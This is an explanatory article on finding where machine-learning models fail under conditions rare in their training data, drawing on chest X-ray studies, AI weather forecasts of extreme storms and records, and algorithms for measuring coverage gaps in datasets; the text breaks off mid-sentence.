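# Finding where a model fails under conditions that were rare in its training data

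## What a weak region is and why average scores hide it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples. Developers give it many inputs paired with the right answers, such as X-ray images and their diagnoses, and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match. They then test it on new examples and usually report one average score. A model with a good average can still fail repeatedly on one small, recognisable kind of input, such as night-time images with snow. The development data often contained few examples of that kind. Researchers have built many methods for finding such inputs before they come up in use, and these methods share a few terms.

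### Slices, support and the usual criterion

Developers normally split their examples into three parts. They fit the model on training data, use validation data to choose between versions of it, and reserve test data for the final score. They have to search for failures outside the training data because large neural networks often fit their training examples almost perfectly, so the few mistakes there reveal little about new cases, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. Held-out data is data that developers keep out of both the training and the search so that they can check what the search found.

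The simplest score is the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong. A loss gives more detail because it also measures how wrong each answer is. For yes-or-no questions, the common choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. A model scores 0.105 on a case if it gave the true answer a probability of 90%, and 2.303 if it gave it 10%. A model that always answers "50%" scores 0.693 on every case.

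A slice is a subset of the data whose examples share a property, and its support is the number of examples in it. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a table of 16 loan applicants. The model is right about 13 of them, or 81%. It is right about all seven women, six of the nine men, and two of the four men aged between 30 and 50. The model looks weak on that last slice, but its support is only four, so one different answer would change its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

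A weak slice is one on which the model's error is clearly higher than on the rest of the data. Yu and colleagues write the usual criterion as a difference of means. The mean loss on the slice must exceed the mean loss overall by more than a chosen threshold:

$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{all}} > \tau$$

Nothing in the mathematics fixes τ. Someone has to decide how large a shortfall matters for the job at hand.

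Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compare the slice with everything outside it instead. If the slice makes up a share *p* of the data, the two versions are related by

$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{all}} = (1-p)\,(\bar{\ell}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{rest}})$$

A slice's loss can be compared with the average over all the data or with the average over the rest of the data. The two gaps are nearly the same for a small slice, but for a large one the gap to the overall average is smaller, because the slice makes up much of that average. Chung and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its log loss is 0.35 over about 30,000 people, 0.41 on the 20,000 men and 0.22 on the 10,000 women, so men are 0.06 worse than the overall figure but 0.19 worse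 than women. The model does worst on people with doctorates, at 0.56, but there are only about 400 of them, so bringing their loss down to the average would improve the overall figure by about 0.003.

Developers want to find weak regions, the parts of the input space (all the inputs the model could receive) where the model fails systematically. A weak slice of a dataset is evidence of a weak region, but the region exists whether or not anyone has sampled from it.

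### What averaging does to a rare failure

Suppose that 1% of cases belong to a slice on which the model is wrong half the time, and that it is wrong on 5% of everything else. The overall error rate is

$$0.01 \times 50\% + 0.99 \times 5\% = 5.45\%$$

A random test set of 2,000 cases will contain about 20 from the slice. The model will get about 10 of those wrong, along with about 99 of the other 1,980, so a person who read every mistake would find that fewer than one in ten came from the slice. If the test set had no cases from the slice, the measured error rate would be 5%.

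The difference between 5% and 5.45% is too small to notice, because with 2,000 cases, chance alone moves a measured error rate near 5% by about half a percentage point from one test set to the next. Nobody can tell from the overall score whether the model has this weakness, or whether the test set could have revealed it.

A random sample of 2,000 cases will practically never miss a condition that affects 1% of cases, but it will miss one that affects 0.1% of cases about 13.5% of the time (0.999^2000). Developers also often take the test set from the same collection as the training data instead of sampling at random from the setting where the model will be used, so a condition missing from one set is likely to be missing from the other.

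Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on, then exposes a hidden weakness. If the model in the example is moved to a clinic where the difficult slice makes up 10% of cases, its error rate becomes 9.5%, even though the model has not changed.

In the example, the 5% background error is random in the sense that no describable property separates the cases the model gets wrong from those it gets right. The 50% error is systematic because the model is ten times as likely to make a mistake on a case in the slice. *GH-ESD* (2025), which introduces a method for finding weak slices in tasks such as object detection, treats this as a matter of degree and counts error as systematic if it rises consistently as cases fit a proposed description more strongly. By that definition, a detector has a systematic problem with snow if it consistently misses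 more objects as the snow gets heavier.

However, errors are random only relative to the descriptions somebody has tried. They can look patternless for years because nobody wrote down the property they share.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

That happened with chest X-rays. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray.

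In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network that another researcher had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, provided by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The collection's labels cover 14 conditions but not whether the patient had a chest drain. A radiologist reviewed the network's false alarms and misses and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set as drained or undrained, and the team scored the network on each group separately.

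They measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. The 0.77 matters most to a doctor, because a patient with a drain is already under treatment, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

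Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, but that does not quite fit their other figures. If the cases with and without drains are compared against the same images, the overall AUC is the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, and an 80% share gives 0.91. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tabulate later labels by non-experts in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-world Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. By those labels, 63% of the collapsed lungs in the collection's standard test split had a drain (1,692 of 2,665), which would give 0.88. With either share, drained cases are the majority and raise the average.

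In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) published counts by drain status for 4,758 images, half of them with a collapsed lung. A model that ignored the lungs and reported a collapsed lung only when a drain was present would be right on 3,866 of these images, or 81%, but would miss all 626 untreated cases.

Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images for others to adapt. When only a final layer was trained for the task, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.870 to 0.964. But none did better than guessing on small lung collapses without a chest tube, which made up 138 of the 4,758 images, while two found more than 95% of the small collapses with a tube. Retraining the whole network helped only partly. The best result on the small untreated cases that Li and colleagues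 single out was a detection rate of 72%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" to mean that the data contains unrecognised subsets that affect the model's performance. They say that low prevalence, unreliable labels, subtle visual signs and misleading correlations such as the drain all make it more likely, so rarity is only one of several causes. Rarity seems to play a part in their hip-fracture example, where a model with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. In their example from X-rays of arms and legs, the model did best on images with metal hardware (AUC 0.98), although they made up only 11% of the abnormal cases. Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, but the AUC there was 0.76, probably because the original labels had marked only 60% of those joints as abnormal.

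The drain result has held up in other data. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a different public collection, CheXpert. They tested them against a fixed set of 300 images without the condition, varying only the images of collapsed lungs. The AUC was 0.85 when every collapsed lung had a drain, 0.77 when none did, and 0.81 for an equal mixture. The choice of test images alone can therefore change the AUC of the same model by 0.08. On images from the NIH collection, the same networks dropped to 0.74 on the mixture and 0.66 without drains, because distribution shift added to their weakness on cases without drains.

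Newer kinds of model still have the problem, though its size varies a lot. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that match images to written descriptions. Five did better on cases with a chest drain, and the sixth was no better than chance at spotting collapsed lungs in the study's main dataset. Pedersen and colleagues trained a classifier on top of one of those six and found only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812.

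Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) provide a clear counter-example in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, which examined a commercial system on several subgroups, including ones defined by drain status. The abstract reports an AUC of 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and no subgroup that was worse by the study's margin of 0.05. A thoroughly trained system may not have this kind of weak slice, so it is something to check for in each model.

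### Rare in training and rare in use

Undrained collapsed lungs were the minority in the NIH collection, but they are the normal case in an emergency department, where a patient who has just arrived usually doesn't have a drain yet. How often a condition appears in training affects whether the model handles it well, but the total harm from failures depends on how often the condition appears in use and how much harm each failure does.

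The same weak slice can therefore be serious for one user and irrelevant to another. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes an image classifier that seemed to do badly on two rare kinds of car photograph, those taken from inside the car and those of racing cars. A self-driving car company can ignore the interior photographs, but a Formula 1 broadcaster needs the classifier to work on racing cars.

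### Recorded, unrecorded and absent conditions

How to look for a weak region depends on what the test data holds.

When the data includes examples of the rare condition and a column records it, a developer can score the model on each value of that column and on combinations of columns. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* did this for mammograms and found that a model missed more abnormalities when the image showed architectural distortion, a recorded finding, even after allowing for breast density, race and age. This approach is difficult because there are many possible combinations and most have few examples, so their scores need confidence intervals.

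The drains were visible in the X-rays, but neither the NIH collection nor CheXpert came with drain labels, so no table of results could show the gap until someone added them. Labelling takes expert time, so researchers often train a second model to produce the labels, with mixed results. The drain detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, and its developers discarded every prediction that was not confident. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images from their data by eye and found that three contained a drain the automatic labels had missed. Labelling also requires someone to have thought of drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that some causes of failure lie in the image signal itself and never enter a clinical record. When nobody has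 named the condition, researchers can use slice discovery, which searches automatically for weak slices without needing them defined in advance.

A weakness is hardest to find when the test data does not contain the condition that causes it. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested how well a commercial system judged whether tubes and catheters in a patient's chest were in the right place. Even with 2,568 X-ray studies and specialists to label them, they could not calculate an AUC for tracheostomy tubes, because every one in the test set was correctly placed. They also had too few feeding tubes with a guidewire still inside to analyse. Better labels or a better search of the same images would not have helped. The missing cases have to come from new patients or from images that someone alters or simulates.

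## How models perform on conditions that training barely covered

The chest X-ray results don't show how much of the model's weakness comes from having too few examples. Collapsed lungs without a drain were the minority in training, but they also lack an easy visual clue, and either fact could explain the misses. Researchers can separate the two by removing a condition from the training data, retraining the model and measuring how much its performance drops.

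Weather forecasting suits this kind of experiment because storm strength is measured and global records go back decades. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. An AI model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts it 6 or 12 hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to several days. Physics-based models instead solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move.

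### A weather model retrained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the experiment on FourCastNet, an AI weather model. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. The team made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

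| Training set | What the team took out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though consistently too weak |
| Random | A random 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same as the full set |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, also 25% | Far too weak |
| No western Pacific | Moments with pressure that low in the tropical western Pacific | Between the two |
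| No North Atlantic | Moments with pressure that low in the tropical North Atlantic | Between the two |

The 988 hPa cutoff removes roughly the storms of Category 3 and above. The random set is a control for the effect of having a quarter less data. The team trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set from different random starting values, for 25 models in total. They tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they counted as Category 5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 5,100 forecasts per training set.

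The models trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them. When a forecast started a day before the storm crossed the 988 hPa cutoff, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening, and its pressure barely dropped below 980 hPa. When a forecast started a day after the storm had crossed the cutoff, the predicted storm weakened. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

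In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full and random sets showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone relying on those forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign in the output that it could be stronger.

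The usual scores would not have revealed this failure either. The models trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether bad physics caused the failure. In a real cyclone, the wind and the pressure pattern balance each other in a known way. The forecasts broke that balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, but they did so about as much whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The imbalance therefore can't explain the difference between the models, and the missing examples are the best remaining explanation.

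The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. It also tests a model with no examples of a condition, which is more severe than having a few. The team expects other AI weather models to behave similarly because they learn in a similar way, but retraining newer ones would cost much more.

### Why missing examples leave the answer open

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss over all the examples. If a slice makes up a share *p* of them, lowering the loss on the slice by Δ lowers the average by only *p*Δ. Doing better on a rare slice therefore lowers the average only slightly, and doing better on an absent slice doesn't lower it at all. Developers can give rare examples extra weight, but only if the training data contains some.

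A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that all the training inputs *x* lie between 0 and 1, and that the right answer is always equal to *x*. Two rules fit this data perfectly:

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \min(x, 1)$$

At *x* = 2 the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 1. Nothing in the training data favours either, so the choice depends on how the model is built and trained.

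A few examples narrow the range of plausible answers but still leave uncertainty. The standard error of an average (the typical size of its chance error) is σ/√*n*, where σ is the spread of the individual values and *n* is the number of examples. An average over 4 cases is therefore ten times as uncertain as one over 400. A neural network does something more complicated than averaging and can also learn from similar cases, but having few examples still makes its answers less reliable.

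When the FourCastNet copies had to go beyond their training data for Hurricane Lee, they all erred towards the storm strengths in that data, much like the second rule. Developers sometimes train several copies of a model and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but here the copies made similar errors.

### Help from similar storms elsewhere

The models that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better. They forecast strengthening for every storm tested in that ocean, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the models trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong storms to learn from overall, since the western Pacific supplied about 51% of the strong cyclones in the data. They were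 surprised that the models did so well, because a storm's location can be inferred from the inputs, so a model could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms from outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hPa, but these did not help the model with the cyclones that had been left out. The two kinds of storm develop differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as moist air rises and condenses, and their winds peak near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts, and can combine low pressure with fairly light winds.

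In these results, FourCastNet failed to extrapolate beyond its training data, but it partly managed to transfer what it had learned from similar cases elsewhere.

Another study that Sun and Hassanzadeh worked on, about the 2024 floods in Dubai, uses the word "translocation" for transfer between regions. The rainfall was roughly twice the highest value for the region in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of the field, reports that two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, still forecast it up to eight days ahead. Comparable rain had fallen in other parts of the world, so the forecasts look like extrapolation only if one counts just the local examples. The Dubai forecasts show that transfer can work, but a single event is not enough to estimate how often it does.

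The number of local examples can be a poor guide to what a model's training data covered. Sun and colleagues point out that AI weather models often rescale each variable by its global average and spread, so a value that is unprecedented in one city can be well within the range of the training data.

### Generating the storms that are missing

If the records contain no similar storm anywhere, evaluators have to create one. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a fast AI model to steer a physics-based simulation towards rare weather. A generative model could also produce the storm directly, but only if it can go beyond its own training data.

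Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, tested how StormGen, a model of hourly rainfall over southeast Texas, performs on extreme storms withheld from its training. StormGen takes the opening hours of a storm and generates many possible continuations. The team set a boundary based on combinations of duration and peak intensity, and removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld window. For a typical window, 34.4% of the continuations, or about 11 of the 32, came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. That share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

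Tsao and colleagues gave StormGen a single hour of rainfall from Harvey and generated 64 continuations, which lasted between 32 and 96 hours. The available record of the real storm covers 71 hours. The median 24-hour rainfall in the continuations over two watersheds north of central Houston was 268 mm, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data, although the reference value fell within their range. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that StormGen tends to produce long, wet storms, and say that its output needs calibrating before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur.

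This does not contradict the FourCastNet result, because StormGen's task was easier. The team specified that StormGen should produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. The boundary also applied to combinations of duration and peak, so the training data could still include long storms with moderate peaks and short storms with high ones. StormGen may therefore have recombined familiar properties more than it extrapolated. That is useful for making test cases, but it is weak evidence that a model could forecast a storm like Harvey without having trained on one.

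### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Researchers can test how a model handles new extremes without retraining it, because the climate keeps producing them. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Results from individual events had been mixed. In a presentation of the work, Zhang and colleagues note that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

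The team divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. They counted a record whenever a reading passed the most extreme value for its cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With two readings a day, heat records made up about one reading in 1,100, so even large errors on them hardly change an overall score. The number of separate events is much smaller, because one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells and on several days.

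Across all readings, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three AI models were better on wind. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at nearly every range, especially in the first few days. The AI models also forecast fewer records than occurred. The same pattern held in 2018.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a reading broke the old record. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and HRES only slightly underestimated large heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues say the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old local record. If a model never forecast anything above the old record, a record broken by 5°C would produce an error of 5°C.

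A local cap is odd, though, if models can apply what they learn in one place or season to another. A temperature that would set an April record in Paris is ordinary there in July, and ordinary in April in many hotter places. Most of these records were probably within the range the models had seen in training. Either transfer was incomplete or something besides missing examples kept the forecasts too low.

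### Forecasting the average of what might happen

One candidate is the way these models are trained. Developers usually train AI models that give a single forecast to minimise squared error. If *Y* is the temperature that will occur and *a* is the forecast, the expected squared error is

$$E[(Y-a)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-a)^2$$

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *a* equals the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 40°C and a 90% chance of reaching 32°C. The best forecast by this measure is 32.8°C. Even a model with the exact probabilities will never forecast a record in this situation, however much data it is trained on, although records will occur on one such day in ten.

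Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this makes the comparison with HRES unfair, because HRES simulates one possible future and does not average over them. They point out that on records, HRES also beat the average of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states whose spread gives the probability of each outcome.

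This argument explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it does not fully explain their larger errors. In the example, a single simulation with the correct odds would forecast 40°C on one day in ten, which is the right number of records, but usually on the wrong days. On days that did reach 40°C, its root mean square error would be 7.6°C, slightly worse than the 7.2°C error from forecasting the average. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as its finer grid or a tendency to forecast high temperatures.

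Testing forecasts only on days when a record was broken makes a tendency to forecast extremes too often look like skill. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better, so this bias alone probably doesn't explain its lead.

Wessel and colleagues compared probability forecasts of heat in 2022 from two Google DeepMind AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, FGN's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the forecast range, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted,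 compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, but its Brier scores were still worse than those of the AI ensembles.

The result depends partly on which data is treated as the truth. For 2022, ECMWF's ERA5 reconstruction of the weather contained 622,799 heat records and another ECMWF reconstruction contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles had mixed results on the ERA5 records and clearly won on the other set. On readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for records were 7% to 19% better. The same problem can arise with any slice of extreme values, because small measurement differences determine which cases fall in the slice.

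Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to struggle with records too, since they learn from the same history. Wessel and colleagues found that these models struggled no more with heat in 2022 than the physics-based ensemble did. They studied only one variable in one year, and they say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Still, rarity seems to explain less of the models' errors in the record comparison than it first appeared to. It remains the best explanation for the FourCastNet failure, because all 25 models had the same training objective but different training data.

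### When rarity does not produce weakness

Strong cyclones are rare, but the newest AI models forecast some aspects of them better than physics-based models do. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 cyclones of Category 1 and above, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. FourCastNet 3 is a successor to the model in the retraining experiment. The AI models had seen strong cyclones in training, so the study tests them on conditions that were rare in training rather than absent from it.

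For the 2025 storms, GenCast and FGN forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium range, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The training data may be part of the cause, since ERA5 understates cyclone winds. Developers had further trained both models on more detailed data, but the storms they forecast still resembled ERA5's in strength. Adding more storms to the training data won't fix the forecasts if the recorded winds for those storms are also too low.

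Forecasts of the storms' paths were much better. The team scored each ensemble by the probability it gave to the storm's actual positions. Among the 41 storms in 2025 that tracking software could find in enough of the forecasts, FGN beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% and GenCast beat it on 78%. For the earlier storms, GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble on 68% and FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%. In 2025, the AI models' lead on a combined score for wind, pressure and related variables was also larger around cyclones than over the whole globe. If models were always weaker in rare conditions, one would expect a smaller lead around cyclones.

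Large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, and those winds are common, so a model can learn from thousands of ordinary days how they carry a storm. This explains why FourCastNet could forecast the paths of Category 5 storms without having seen any storm of that strength. Training data can therefore cover a case well for one question, such as a storm's path, and barely cover it for another.

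Chalumeau and colleagues also used the physics-based ensemble to help distinguish errors caused by a storm category's rarity from errors caused by its difficulty. The ensemble does not learn from past storms the way an AI model does, so if both do worse on a category, that category is probably harder to forecast. GenCast's position scores for 2021 to 2023 rose and fell with the ensemble's across categories. FourCastNet 3's scores got steadily worse as storms got stronger, while the ensemble's improved above Category 2. Scarce training data could explain that pattern, although the study did not test this.

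Some rare conditions make the task easier. Metal hardware did so in the limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, probably because metal stands out clearly.

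## Finding gaps in the training data

Rare conditions are a sensible place to look for a model's weaknesses, though they are not always hard for the model. A developer can find them before the model has made any errors. Finding individual rare conditions only requires counting the examples of each one. Rare combinations are harder to find because there are so many possible combinations. For example, a dataset can have many images taken at night and many images of snow, but almost none of snow at night.

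### Counting combinations

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) gives a method for finding gaps in data with recorded attributes. It describes each combination as a pattern, which fixes the values of some attributes and marks the others X, meaning any value. Suppose a driving dataset has 10,000 images and three yes/no attributes, in the order night, snow, cyclist. The pattern 1XX matches every night-time image, and 11X matches every image of snow at night, with or without a cyclist.

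| | No cyclist | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Day, no snow | 5,313 | 899 |
| Day, snow | 728 | 60 |
| Night, no snow | 2,748 | 240 |
| Night, snow | 11 | 1 |

The developer also chooses a threshold for how many examples are enough. A pattern is covered if its support reaches the threshold and uncovered otherwise.

The dataset has 3,000 images taken at night and 800 with snow. If the two conditions were unrelated, about 240 images would have both, but only 12 do, perhaps because the drivers stayed home on snowy nights. With a threshold of 30, the pattern 11X is therefore uncovered. So are 110 and 111, but a developer who knows about 11X learns little from seeing them listed, because neither can match more than those 12 images.

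Asudeh and colleagues therefore look only for maximal uncovered patterns. A pattern's parents are the more general patterns that result from changing one of its fixed values to X. A pattern *P* is maximal uncovered, for a threshold *m*, if

$$\text{support}(P) < m \quad \text{and} \quad \text{support}(P') \ge m \ \text{ for every parent } P'$$

The parents of 11X are 1XX and X1X, which both have ample support, so 11X is a maximal uncovered pattern. It is the only one in the table.

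The threshold of about 30 is a rule of thumb from statistics for how many people a survey needs from each subgroup. Asudeh and colleagues checked it on COMPAS, a set of 6,889 criminal records published by the news organisation ProPublica. They trained a simple classifier to predict reoffending, varying the number of Hispanic women in the training data from 0 to 80. Its accuracy on other Hispanic women started below 50% and rose more slowly after about 40 examples. But they tested it on only 20 women, so a single prediction changed the accuracy by five percentage points. A neural network learning from images might also need a very different number of examples.

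The COMPAS data also shows that a combination of attribute values can have too few records even when each value alone has enough. With four attributes (sex, age, race and marital status) and a threshold of 10 records, every single value was covered, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which fixed only two attributes. One was widowed Hispanic people. The data included only two of them, both repeat offenders, so a model could easily learn to wrongly predict that others in this group will reoffend.

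### Searching without counting every pattern

A yes/no attribute has three possible entries in a pattern: yes, no or X. Three such attributes give 3³ = 27 patterns, and ten give 59,049. If attribute *i* has *cᵢ* possible values, the number of patterns is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} (c_i + 1)$$

Ten attributes with five values each give about 60 million.

The search can skip many patterns because adding a condition to a pattern never increases its support. A top-down search starts with the pattern that matches everything, adds one condition at a time, and abandons a branch when it reaches an uncovered pattern. A bottom-up search starts with the fully specified combinations and adds their counts to get the support of more general patterns. It abandons a branch when it reaches a covered pattern.

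In the driving example, the top-down search counts 25 of the 27 patterns because the only gap is near the bottom. The bottom-up search counts nine (the eight cells of the table and 11X). The top-down search does better when the gaps are broad. Asudeh and colleagues' third algorithm, DeepDiver, goes straight down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs to a maximal one. It can then rule out every pattern more general or more specific than that one.

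All three algorithms took less than two minutes on a million Airbnb listings with up to 17 attributes, and DeepDiver was generally at least as fast as the others. A method that counts every pattern and then compares the uncovered ones did not finish within the time limit in any test.

No algorithm can find every gap quickly in all cases, because the list of gaps can be very long. Asudeh and colleagues prove this by constructing a dataset with 20 rows and 20 yes/no attributes that has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50, they found several thousand, but only one of those fixed a single attribute and fewer than 40 fixed two.

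Developers can therefore search only for patterns that fix one or two attributes, which took about 10 seconds even with 35 attributes. This search would miss a gap such as cyclists on snowy nights if every pair of those conditions was common in the dataset.

### Combination coverage from software testing

Software testers have a similar problem, because some programs fail only when certain settings occur together. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe ways to measure how many combinations a set of tests includes. The basic measure is *t*-way coverage, the share of all valid combinations of *t* values that appear at least once:

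$$CC_t(D) = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}$$

Here *D_t* is the set of combinations in the data and *U_t* is the set of all valid ones. The driving dataset has three pairs of attributes with four combinations each. All 12 of these two-way combinations appear, so two-way coverage is 100%. A single image of a cyclist on a snowy night brings three-way coverage to 100% as well, so the measure does not detect the shortage of such images.

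In ordinary software, one occurrence of a faulty combination is often enough to reveal the fault, because the combination fails every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a machine-learning model learns through repetition, so one example may have no effect. They therefore measured how often each combination occurred, rather than only whether it occurred. In their pilot study on one dataset, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always help.

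Checking for presence alone is more useful for comparing two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure of the difference, which is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. If *T* is data from where the model will be used and *S* is its training data, the measure is

$$SDCC_t(T \setminus S) = \frac{|T_t \setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}$$

It is 0 if the training data contains every combination found in use and 1 if it contains none.

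*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a test with overhead images of aircraft. A model trained on images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the two-way combinations in the southern images than vice versa. The result is consistent with the coverage measure, although the two regions could also differ in other ways.

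Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, tested whether combinatorial coverage is linked to classification errors in six public datasets. They separated the test cases each classifier got right from those it got wrong, then measured how many of the combinations in the training data were missing from each group. The groups differed in almost every setting, and the difference tended to grow with the classifier's accuracy. They take this as evidence that coverage can be used to predict errors.

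However, unequal group sizes would produce the same result. The breast-cancer test sets had about 114 cases, so a classifier with 92% accuracy got about 105 right and 9 wrong. Nine cases will contain fewer combinations than 105. The only setting with almost no difference was a decision tree on yeast data, where 48% accuracy made the two groups nearly equal in size.

A better test is to compare the model's accuracy on inputs whose combinations of conditions all appear in the training data with its accuracy on other inputs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) made this comparison on altered images of handwritten digits and reports higher accuracy on the first group.

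### Distance to the nearest training examples

Few collections of images or text come with a full table of attributes. Developers can instead use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input so that similar inputs lie close together. A second neural network usually produces the embedding, though developers can also use the model's own internal features. An input whose embedding is far from those of all the training examples suggests a gap in the training data.

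*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) turns each exam-style question into 1,024 numbers and measures its distance from a training set *D* as

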